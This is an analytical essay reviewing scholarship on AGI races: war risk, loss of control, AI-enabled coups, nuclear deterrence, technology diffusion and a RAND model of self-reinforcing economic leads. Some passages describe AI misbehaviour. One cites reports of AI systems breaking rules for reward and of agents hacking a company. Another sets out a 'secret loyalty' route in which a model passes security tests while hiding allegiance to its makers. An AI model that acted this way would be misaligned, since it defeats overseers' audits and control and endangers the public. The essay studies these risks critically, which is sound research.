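If China believed that an American project would soon neutralise its nuclear weapons, it would face a threat to its survival. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think that China might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the project succeeded. They report that in one war game about an AI race, the sides that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

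Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then the rival is not racing either, and there is no need to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. But a rival could watch its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
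- The rival might believe that it could still win. But then the race must be very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the research, the American lead shrinks, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Strict security would also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman answer the case of an unaware rival too quickly. Aschenbrenner's argument shows that a country can have a reason to race against a rival that has not started, and it might even finish before the rival understands what is happening. But for that to happen, Beijing would have to overlook what Americans say in public. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

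Rendall and colleagues give stronger reasons to doubt that a government would deliberately attack. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, which is also when a lead would be most valuable.

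A war could also begin without anyone deciding to stop an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could upset nuclear deterrence. Swarms of AI-guided drones could cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened to use force. AI that located submarines and missiles would make a first strike more tempting, and a country that merely suspected its enemy had such AI might put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Faster decisions would leave less time to call the other side and calm a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A country losing ground might also hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan could be another source of conflict, because China claims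 it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

War could start in these ways even if governments are irrational or poorly informed, and even if superintelligence never arrives. They are a better reason to think that racing raises the risk of war than the prediction that a government losing the race would calmly choose to attack.

### Would the winner keep control?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk from humans losing control of a superintelligence is greater if the system is decisive, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. The consequences would be worse, because a system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely. A decisive system would have to outclass the other advanced AI systems of its day as well as existing armies, which suggests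 that AI was improving extremely fast. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

A leading country might instead pull ahead gradually, as in Davidson's scenario of one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because rivals would see it coming and could spy or attack, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. If they are wrong, the leader might have enough time to keep its systems under control, but the risk of attack might rise because its rivals would also have more time to attack.

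Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the effect of haste with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The *capability frontier* is the most capable AI that a developer has built or deployed so far. The *safety range* is the level of capability that the developer can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Tests can show a developer that its frontier is about to leave the range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A developer in a race may feel unable to stop, and then much of its safety testing is wasted.

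Racing also gives researchers less time to use each generation of models to prepare for the next. If AI advances twice as fast, they have half as long. This weakens the argument that racing helps safety research by delivering capable systems sooner. A racing country could make up for the lost time by putting many more AI assistants to work on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push most human and AI labour into increasing capabilities and defending against the rival.

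Some evidence suggests that the worry about control is reasonable. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This doesn't prove that a superintelligence would escape control, and the survey records only opinion. But having many developers increases the risk, because the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

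If humans lose control of AI, no country wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to argue against the belief that an intelligence explosion would give power to the leader. The explosion might give one system an enormous lead in capability, but it would also make it less likely that anyone could still control that system.

### What an obedient system would do to the winner

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if there is no war and the system does what its operators want, the few people in a company or the national security establishment who control it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens that their country has over its enemies. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of those few people. A race makes this worse, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

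Better technical control would not solve the problem, since a coup would need a system that follows orders. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence might have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They suspect that even this might not make superintelligence compatible with limited government. If nothing could limit such power, the best result might be an enlightened despotism, which they note is not what the framers of the American constitution intended.

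Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point more generally. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take over. A person or group could use obedient AGI to achieve world domination. Countries could start a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could add up until society collapsed. Finally, people could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, each of them obedient, until humans no longer governed. Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the first risk. The second could even rise as the first falls, because evidence that AI will reliably obey is also evidence that a dictator could rely on it.

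Like Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk that includes war and loss of control. But their third danger is that one's own country might lose the race, and they mention the possibility of an American dictator only in passing. Their argument can therefore persuade someone who completely trusts the United States government. Katzke and Futerman also have to show that a victorious democracy would be a danger to itself.

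American presidents have had the power to order a nuclear attack for decades, and none has used it to become a dictator. This seems to count against the claim that the first AGI developer is a danger whoever it is. But a nuclear weapon cannot patrol a street, collect taxes or run a ministry, so a president who wanted to rule by force would still need many people to obey, and many of them might refuse. Superintelligence would be different only if it could do the work of those people.

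### How a small group could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, resign or leak the plan, so anyone who wants to seize power has to win over or intimidate a lot of them. If AI can do their jobs, their cooperation is no longer needed.

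They describe three routes. In the most open one, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He might say that this makes the army more efficient, or that the armed forces have to obey their commander anyway. He would not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

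Another route is secret loyalty. The leaders of an AI company train a system that appears to serve its customers and obey the law but is actually loyal to the leaders. It passes security tests, and governments put it into military robots and other important systems. It acts on its secret loyalty only when it is in a position to succeed. Once AI does most AI research, each generation of these systems could build the same loyalty into the next, and few human employees would be left to notice.

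The remaining route is exclusive access. During an intelligence explosion, a few people inside the leading project might have AI that is far better than anyone else's. They could have huge numbers of copies work on political strategy, propaganda, hacking or new weapons, while everyone who might oppose them had only older models. This AI would also help with the other two routes. A president could use it to plan how to fill the army with loyal machines, or a chief executive to hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

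A coup requires a lead in AI only if it depends on exclusive access. A president in the tenth country to obtain AGI could still fill the army with systems loyal to him alone. The danger of a coup therefore comes partly from AGI in general. But the first developer also has a period in which no defender has comparable AI.

The argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. It is weakest on physical force, because armies still consist mainly of people, and plotters without soldiers would have to build, buy or hack enough machines to replace them. That gives governments some time, but they could lose much of it without noticing if they automated their armed forces for ordinary military reasons before setting rules about whose orders the machines follow.

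### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures against each route.

| Route | Who could use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Open loyalty to one person** | Heads of state, military commanders | Rules on the legitimate use of government AI; several independent suppliers of military AI |
| **Secret loyalty** | Leaders of AI projects | Independent audits of models, training data and code |
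| **Exclusive access** | Senior people in an AI project or the government | Sharing the best systems with several independent groups |

Davidson and his co-authors want several safeguards in place before AI can give real help with a coup. They think companies should train their models to refuse to help with coups, and let several outside teams test whether the models do refuse. Security measures should also apply to a company's own senior executives, so that no one can secretly use an unrestricted version of the model. No single official should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and both the legislature and the executive should have staff who can oversee AI projects. Governments should avoid merging all advanced development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce some other risk.

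Some of these measures would be easy to adopt. Requiring a country to buy military AI from more than one supplier, for example, resembles ordinary good purchasing. Others conflict with a race to build AGI. A government that fears Chinese spies will not want outside auditors reading the training code, or several organisations holding copies of its best model. Audits also take time, and nobody can yet be confident of finding a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide in a model. A model's refusal to help with a coup also offers little protection if the person planning the coup can have the model retrained.

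Powerful people have one selfish reason to accept such limits. Before AGI exists, a president, a general and a chief executive cannot know which of them would be able to seize power, and each would be at the mercy of whoever did. That reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

### Can democracies and rival companies restrain their own pioneer?

Supporters of an American lead, such as Aschenbrenner, reply that the United States already has a constitutional system for restraining power. Katzke and Futerman quote the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, on how the legislature, the executive and the courts share authority and limit one another. Rival companies could provide another check, as Brockman suggested in 2016. A company with a slightly better model would face competitors that could detect what it was doing, warn the public and defend the systems it attacked.

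This reply is strongest while the lead is small and the company still depends on electricity, chips and employees that a government could cut off. OpenAI's history offers some support, since Sutskever and Brockman prevented Musk from gaining control in 2017. But they could do so because the company still needed them, and they expected this kind of leverage to disappear as AGI approached.

Katzke and Futerman answer that superintelligence would give so much power that effective limits on it seem implausible. Courts and legislatures can restrain a president because soldiers and officials follow the law when the president breaks it. With an army of obedient machines, a president could ignore a ruling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that democratic control requires openness as well as time, and a race gives developers strong reasons to keep their most important work secret.

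Rival companies can restrain one another only if their systems are similarly capable. Brockman's argument applied to agents with "about the same capabilities", while the fear of the first developer is that one company will be far ahead. Keeping several companies level would avoid that, but close competitors also have the least time for caution. A head of state could also still buy loyal systems from any of them.

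How much a democracy can do therefore depends on when it acts. While the leading developer still needs outside help, a democracy can require audits and several suppliers, and give its legislature access to the best models. Rather than depend on that timing, Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence at all. They believe each state would keep to the agreement if it could trust the others to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour cooperation, but are unsure whether countries should back it up by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

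## The case that being first will not decide who dominates

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race, and Katzke and Futerman want nobody to, but all three assume that the first country with superintelligence could defeat all the others. Some scholars doubt this. If they are right, a country that comes second can still catch up, and there is less reason to rush or to fear whoever gets there first.

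Most technologies have had no clear winner. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the computer as an example. It is hard to say whether Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Steve Jobs or Bill Gates won the computer race. Chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan, and every developed country has computers.

### Ding's theory of how countries rise

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book by Wellisz (2024), Ding argues that long-run growth comes from broad adoption across many sectors, and that this determines which nations become powerful. Scholars and policymakers usually concentrate instead on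 the moment of innovation and on which state gets there first, as the university's Elliott School explains in its own *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A common version of their view is the theory of leading sectors, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

The two theories lead to different predictions about which country should have risen during the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated chemicals, one of the leading sectors of the time. The British chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's dyes. If leading sectors decided which country rose, Germany should have replaced Britain as the leading economy, but the United States did. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the American share of world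 manufacturing rose from about 15 per cent in 1880 to 32 per cent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 23 to 14 per cent and Germany's rose only to 15.

Ding attributes the American rise largely to machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. Britain had invented many of the early machine tools, but American factories used them more widely. Methods from gunmaking spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, which all need accurately cut metal parts. The United States had a growing supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, though not the best scientists of the period. Many of these engineers came from colleges that the federal government had supported with land grants since 1862. The country also had common standards for parts such as screws, which made it easier for one factory to use another's methods.

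For AI, this suggests that a country's position in 2050 will depend less on who built the first AGI than on how well its factories, hospitals and government offices use AI. A country that came second could still pull ahead by training more people to apply the technology.

Ding's theory concerns economic growth over decades, so it cannot rule out a weapon that gives its owner a decisive advantage within months. It also rests on a small number of cases, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new technology. AGI might do much of the work that engineers do now. The country with the best AGI could then spread it through its economy without first training a generation of engineers, although any other country with access to a similar system could do the same.

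### Why deployment is slow

Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* are based on an essay he published with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in April 2025. The slides divide the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. First, researchers develop a new capability, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product, for example to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what has become possible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

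Different things limit how fast each stage can go. A model can do well in tests and still be too unreliable for a useful product. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, needed years of experience on real roads, and had to expand slowly because mistakes could kill people. Customers then need time to learn how to use a product, and organisations may have to change their working methods or contracts. Even the law may have to change.

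Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is factory electrification. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In their 2025 essay, they also cited a survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. Because the survey is from 2024, it is weak evidence of how much people use AI now, but it shows that many people can try a technology before it changes much of their work.

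Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument. *At a glance*, a list of their essays with short summaries, describes AGI as "not a milestone" because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, an AI could propose a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see how patients responded.

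In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they clarified that slow deployment is the basis of their argument about jobs, but not of their argument about misuse. The misuse argument depends on resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint, such as keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. Someone can therefore accept that AI will take decades to transform the economy and still worry that a small group will misuse it much sooner.

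### Would the pioneer have to wait?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, rejects both main parts of the argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that they underestimate how different AI may be from earlier technologies. A change can be unlike any earlier one even if it takes decades.

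Competition is one reason to expect faster adoption, since a company that refuses to use AI may lose business to one that does. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* warns against relying too much on this argument. AI companies want their systems used everywhere, but they still face lawsuits, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition.

The first AGI developer could avoid many of these delays by using AI in its own research department, where it would not have to persuade hospitals or wait for a court ruling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and writing code is only part of research. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in August 2026 that two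 early case studies suggested AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though two cases are few and newer models may do better.

The dispute about a pioneer's power therefore depends on what the pioneer could do before its AI spread through the economy. Better models alone would not give it factories or soldiers. But a government could order its armed forces to adopt AI without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay does not cover military AI, so even if they are right about the economy, a pioneer might still be able to win a war.

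### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. American superiority has also failed to persuade it to stop developing them.

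Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it may be willing to go higher if its survival is at stake. A rival's faster economic growth or better drones would not take that option away.

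To escape this situation, a country would need AI that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or intercept almost all of them after launch. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

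An attacker would need to be almost perfectly reliable to destroy all of a rival's weapons. If the rival had 200 separate targets, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each target, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived. Real failures would not be independent, and an attacker might accept some risk. But it would also have to guess these probabilities, and a single surviving weapon might destroy a city.

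Fearon describes several ways in which a nuclear power could make an attack harder, even if it had no AGI of its own:

| What an attacker's AI might do | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|
| **Find submarines** | Use decoys, or move submarines to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
| **Find mobile launchers and bombers** | Use decoys, hide them, or keep bombers in the air |
| **Break into command systems** | Disconnect them from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
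| **Shoot down missiles** | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, undersea drones, or smuggled devices |

Some of these countermeasures exploit limits on what any AI could know. If a general chose an attack route by tossing a coin in a private room, a superintelligent system could not predict the choice because it would lack the necessary information. Decoys also make it harder to combine data from many sensors into a reliable picture of where the weapons are. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that this problem might be too complex for any computer to solve well enough.

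Countries have already adapted in this way. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could avoid missile defences, apparently in part because it feared American ones. Some of the other measures would be dangerous in themselves. Smuggling nuclear weapons into another country, for example, could lead to an accident or a theft. Fearon expects that an AI threat to nuclear forces could set off a costly arms race, even if deterrence survived.

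### The claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner claims instead that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces. Countermeasures are a less convincing answer if the attacker moves very fast. A rival might need years to build new submarines or rebuild its command systems, while an intelligence explosion might take months, so even excellent countermeasures might not be ready in time.

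Fearon accepts that a first strike could become more likely to succeed if the other side did not change its defences. He also says a one-sided advantage in hacking could be very useful in a conventional war, at least for a while. But he thinks a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. The attacker would also face delays, because a design for a drone swarm is useless until factories have built the drones and soldiers or machines have learned to operate them.

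Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash the people in charge of nuclear weapons. But he objects that nobody can sensibly discuss how to defend against an AI that may have any power the laws of physics allow. He adds that racing to get such power would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with it. People who fear the first AGI developer, whoever it is, would agree with him about racing.

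On current evidence, Fearon's argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's. Many of Fearon's countermeasures use technology that exists today, and a rival can begin work on them before anyone builds AGI. Aschenbrenner's claim holds only if new sensors, drones and missile defences work together the first time, without a realistic test. Still, Fearon cannot prove anything about systems that do not exist, and he has less reason for confidence if progress is very fast and the rival has not prepared.

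Katzke and Futerman warn that the fear of being disarmed could still start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. Fearon's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the first developer could safely conquer a nuclear power than to expect that nobody will start a war over AGI.

### What the American nuclear monopoly did and did not allow

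The United States was the first country to develop nuclear weapons, and for a time no rival could respond in kind. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years.

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. Astral Codex Ten credits America's brief nuclear lead with winning the Second World War. But Germany had already surrendered in May, and historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week.

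The monopoly gave the United States much less control over the Soviet Union. Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe and rejected an American plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The United States supplied the city by air for almost a year, until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade.

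The lead achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. Even after destroying Soviet cities, it would not have had an army large enough to occupy the country. The United States was first, but it may never have had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

The lead also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had helped it copy the American plutonium design.

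This history supports the view that being first does not have to lead to domination, but it is only one case. American leaders did not want to start another world war right after the last one. A more ruthless government might have tried to stop the Soviet Union from finishing its bomb, although nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

A lead in AI could be more valuable than a lead in atomic weapons, because an atomic bomb does not help to design the next one or build the factory that makes it. Anthropic discusses the possibility of AI systems that could fully build their own successors. With such a system, the leader might improve its AI many times in four years and use it to plan weapons, factories and espionage. It could also run many copies of the system if it had enough chips and electricity. The American monopoly is a poor guide to how much such a lead could grow.

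It is still uncertain whether self-improvement would be that fast. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real and that coding assistants are making even very hard technical problems in training larger models solvable, but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. Theft could also shorten an AI lead even more than it shortened the nuclear one. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium before it could use the stolen design, whereas a country that stole a finished AI model would need only enough computing power to run it.

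### What remains of the two fears

If these scholars are right, the first AGI developer gets a head start in research and in selling AI, but not the power to rule the world. Other developers can learn from its results, and governments have time to respond. People would then have much less reason to fear the first developer than they do on Aschenbrenner's account.

Even if Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence would not protect everyone from the first AGI developer. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon himself says early users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power did not consider vital. Deterrence also would not prevent the coups at home that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

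The fear of domination remains, because a company or country can become dominant slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson, discussing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that it is normal for new technologies to create powerful monopolies that governments have to restrain, such as the railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T. Something similar may be happening in AI. According to Interconnects, two or perhaps three laboratories are forming an oligopoly with access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

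Someone who fears slow domination should therefore watch who adopts AI most widely, who can manufacture at scale, and whose technical standards and rules other countries follow. Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effects may depend on which country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. Such an advantage could build over years, and RAND's work on decisive economic advantage raises the possibility of it becoming permanent.

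China strongly emphasizes this longer competition. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American approach to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. He writes that Chinese models are still behind but catching up, while Beijing encourages schools to train students to use AI and offers its AI rules as a model to trading partners that adopt Chinese systems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different goals both to constraints on their industry and to Beijing's policy. A chip shortage may therefore be one reason China prefers deploying AI to competing to build the largest models.

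In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the Chinese government also called for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China has an advantage in automated manufacturing too. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The targets do not show how much adoption Beijing has achieved, and many of these robots do not use advanced AI.

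In an interview with The Wire China about his book, Ding argued that political leaders were concentrating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States was better than China at spreading important technologies. China may have improved since then, but a government can install machines and set targets more quickly than it can train people to use a new technology well. The shortage of chips could also slow deployment, because every company and office that uses AI needs computing power.

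## When a temporary lead becomes permanent

The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for slow domination. The countries that industrialised first began to outgrow the rest, which economic historians call the Great Divergence. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with that episode and finds that some countries already clearly lead in investment, performance and adoption. But the United States later overtook Britain, which had led the Industrial Revolution, so an early lead is not necessarily permanent.

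In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026), Sytsma uses a mathematical model to work out when a head start in AGI would fade and when it would become the self-reinforcing lead that RAND calls a decisive economic advantage.

### The gaps between leader and follower

Sytsma imagines two economies, which could be single countries or blocs of allies, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how much better the leader's AI is.
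- **Deployment:** how much more the leader uses AI in production.
- **Hardware:** how much more capacity the leader has in chips, data centres and electricity.
- **Capital:** how much more other equipment, such as factories and machines, the leader has per person.

Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is. Suppose the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI, twice as productive, and its people and AI systems together supply three times as much labour per person as the follower's. If investment responds quickly, the leader's income will be six times the follower's. If investment responds slowly, its income will start at about three and a half times the follower's and rise towards six times as it builds more factories and machines.

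Some forces close the gaps between leader and follower. The follower copies technology, the leader runs out of new places to use AI, and rivals build their own chip factories. Other forces widen the gaps. Using AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it, better AI is worth using more widely, and a richer country can buy more hardware.

Sytsma treats a decisive economic advantage as a change of regime, in which the forces that widen a lead become stronger than those that close it. A head start is only a temporary push. In Sytsma's model, a very large lead can disappear and a small one can become permanent, just as even a small population grows if births outnumber deaths.

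### How a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion

One way for a lead to feed itself is through use. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel: the leader deploys its AI widely, learns from doing so, improves the AI, and then deploys it more widely still. If hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, two equations describe what happens:

- Yearly change in the technology gap = (learning × deployment gap) − (technology closing rate × technology gap)
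- Yearly change in the deployment gap = (pull × technology gap) − (deployment closing rate × deployment gap)

"Learning" is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and "pull" is how strongly better technology increases use. A closing rate of 0.2 means the gap would shrink by about a fifth in a year if nothing widened it. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal and a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10 per cent ahead.

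For a given technology gap, the deployment gap settles where pull and closing balance, at pull divided by the deployment closing rate, times the technology gap. The technology gap then grows if the learning from that much extra use outweighs its own closing rate. This gives the condition for a lead that feeds itself:

**learning × pull > technology closing rate × deployment closing rate**

Suppose learning is 0.5, pull is 0.4 and both closing rates are 0.2. Learning times pull is 0.20, which exceeds the product of the closing rates, 0.04, so the lead grows. A leader that starts 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment would add about 3 percentage points to its technology lead and 2 to its deployment lead in the first year. Over time, both gaps would double roughly every three years. If learning and pull were only 0.1 each, their product would be 0.01, which is below 0.04. The same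 leader would lose about 1 percentage point of each lead in the first year, and the gaps would halve about every seven years.

The follower copies the leader's technology at the same rate in both cases. Diffusion can therefore occur but be too slow to save the follower, and Ding's historical cases do not rule this out.

An intelligence explosion changes the equations more drastically because it makes the technology gap grow by itself instead of closing. In the model, the lead then becomes self-reinforcing even if the leader learns nothing from deployment.

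### Reinvesting in hardware

A shortage of chips or electricity can help the leader, even though it limits how widely the leader can use its better AI. The shortage makes hardware more valuable, and the leader has more money to buy it. Sytsma finds that hardware can protect the leader's position, because the leader spends its extra income on data centres, uses more AI, learns from that use, and earns still more.

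When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition for a growing lead is:

**learning × reinvestment > technology closing rate × (hardware closing rate − reinvestment)**

Reinvestment here means how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the hardware gap. It also appears on the right because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware and so partly offsets the force closing the hardware gap.

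If learning is 0.5, both closing rates are 0.2 and reinvestment is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. If reinvestment is 0.01 instead, the left side falls to 0.005 and the right side rises to 0.038, so the lead shrinks. Sytsma considers reinvestment values from 0.003 to 0.1, which correspond to spending 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The lower figure is close to the world's current spending on cloud computing, and the upper one would amount to a wartime mobilisation.

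Slow capital markets give the follower more time, but they cannot stop the development flywheel. If the technology and deployment gaps are widening each other, they will keep doing so while the leader waits for its new factories.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its initial advantage faded. Each run covered 20 years.

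In about a fifth of the runs, the forces closing the gaps were stronger, and the follower caught up with the leader. In the others, the lead reinforced itself. The leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower in 39 to 62 per cent of all runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. If the two started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become a hundred times as rich in 20 years.

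| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold lead within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| **3 months** | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| **24 months** | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| **24 months** | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead grew, as you would expect if a decisive advantage comes from a shift to conditions in which leads grow. An extra 21 months brought the leader closer to a hundredfold gap if the lead was already going to grow, but didn't save a lead that was going to shrink.

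Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. Those runs took about ten years on average, and the rest tended to take longer. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the 82 runs without an explosion, and the development flywheel drove the other two. The flywheel often started, but the leader ran short of hardware as it used more AI, and its lead then depended on how fast it could build more hardware.

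An intelligence explosion gives the advantage to whoever first has AI that can improve AI, as people who fear the first AGI developer expect. Reinvestment favours whoever can afford the most hardware and use it widely. That could be a large economy that built AGI second, so this route is closer to the fear of domination by a rival.

### Can the follower still act once it is far behind?

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and gave the follower a chance to intervene once the leader was five times as rich. He tested two policies. *Full-stack denial* combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and construction, so that the leader improves its AI more slowly and struggles to deploy it. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

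The table gives the share of these runs in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Policy | Strength | Without an intelligence explosion | With an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-stack denial** | Weak | 30% | 3% |
| | Medium | 68% | 6% |
| | Strong | 93% | 12% |
| **Ecosystem containment** | Weak | 10% | Under 1% |
| | Medium | 15% | Under 1% |
| | Strong | 19% | Under 1% |

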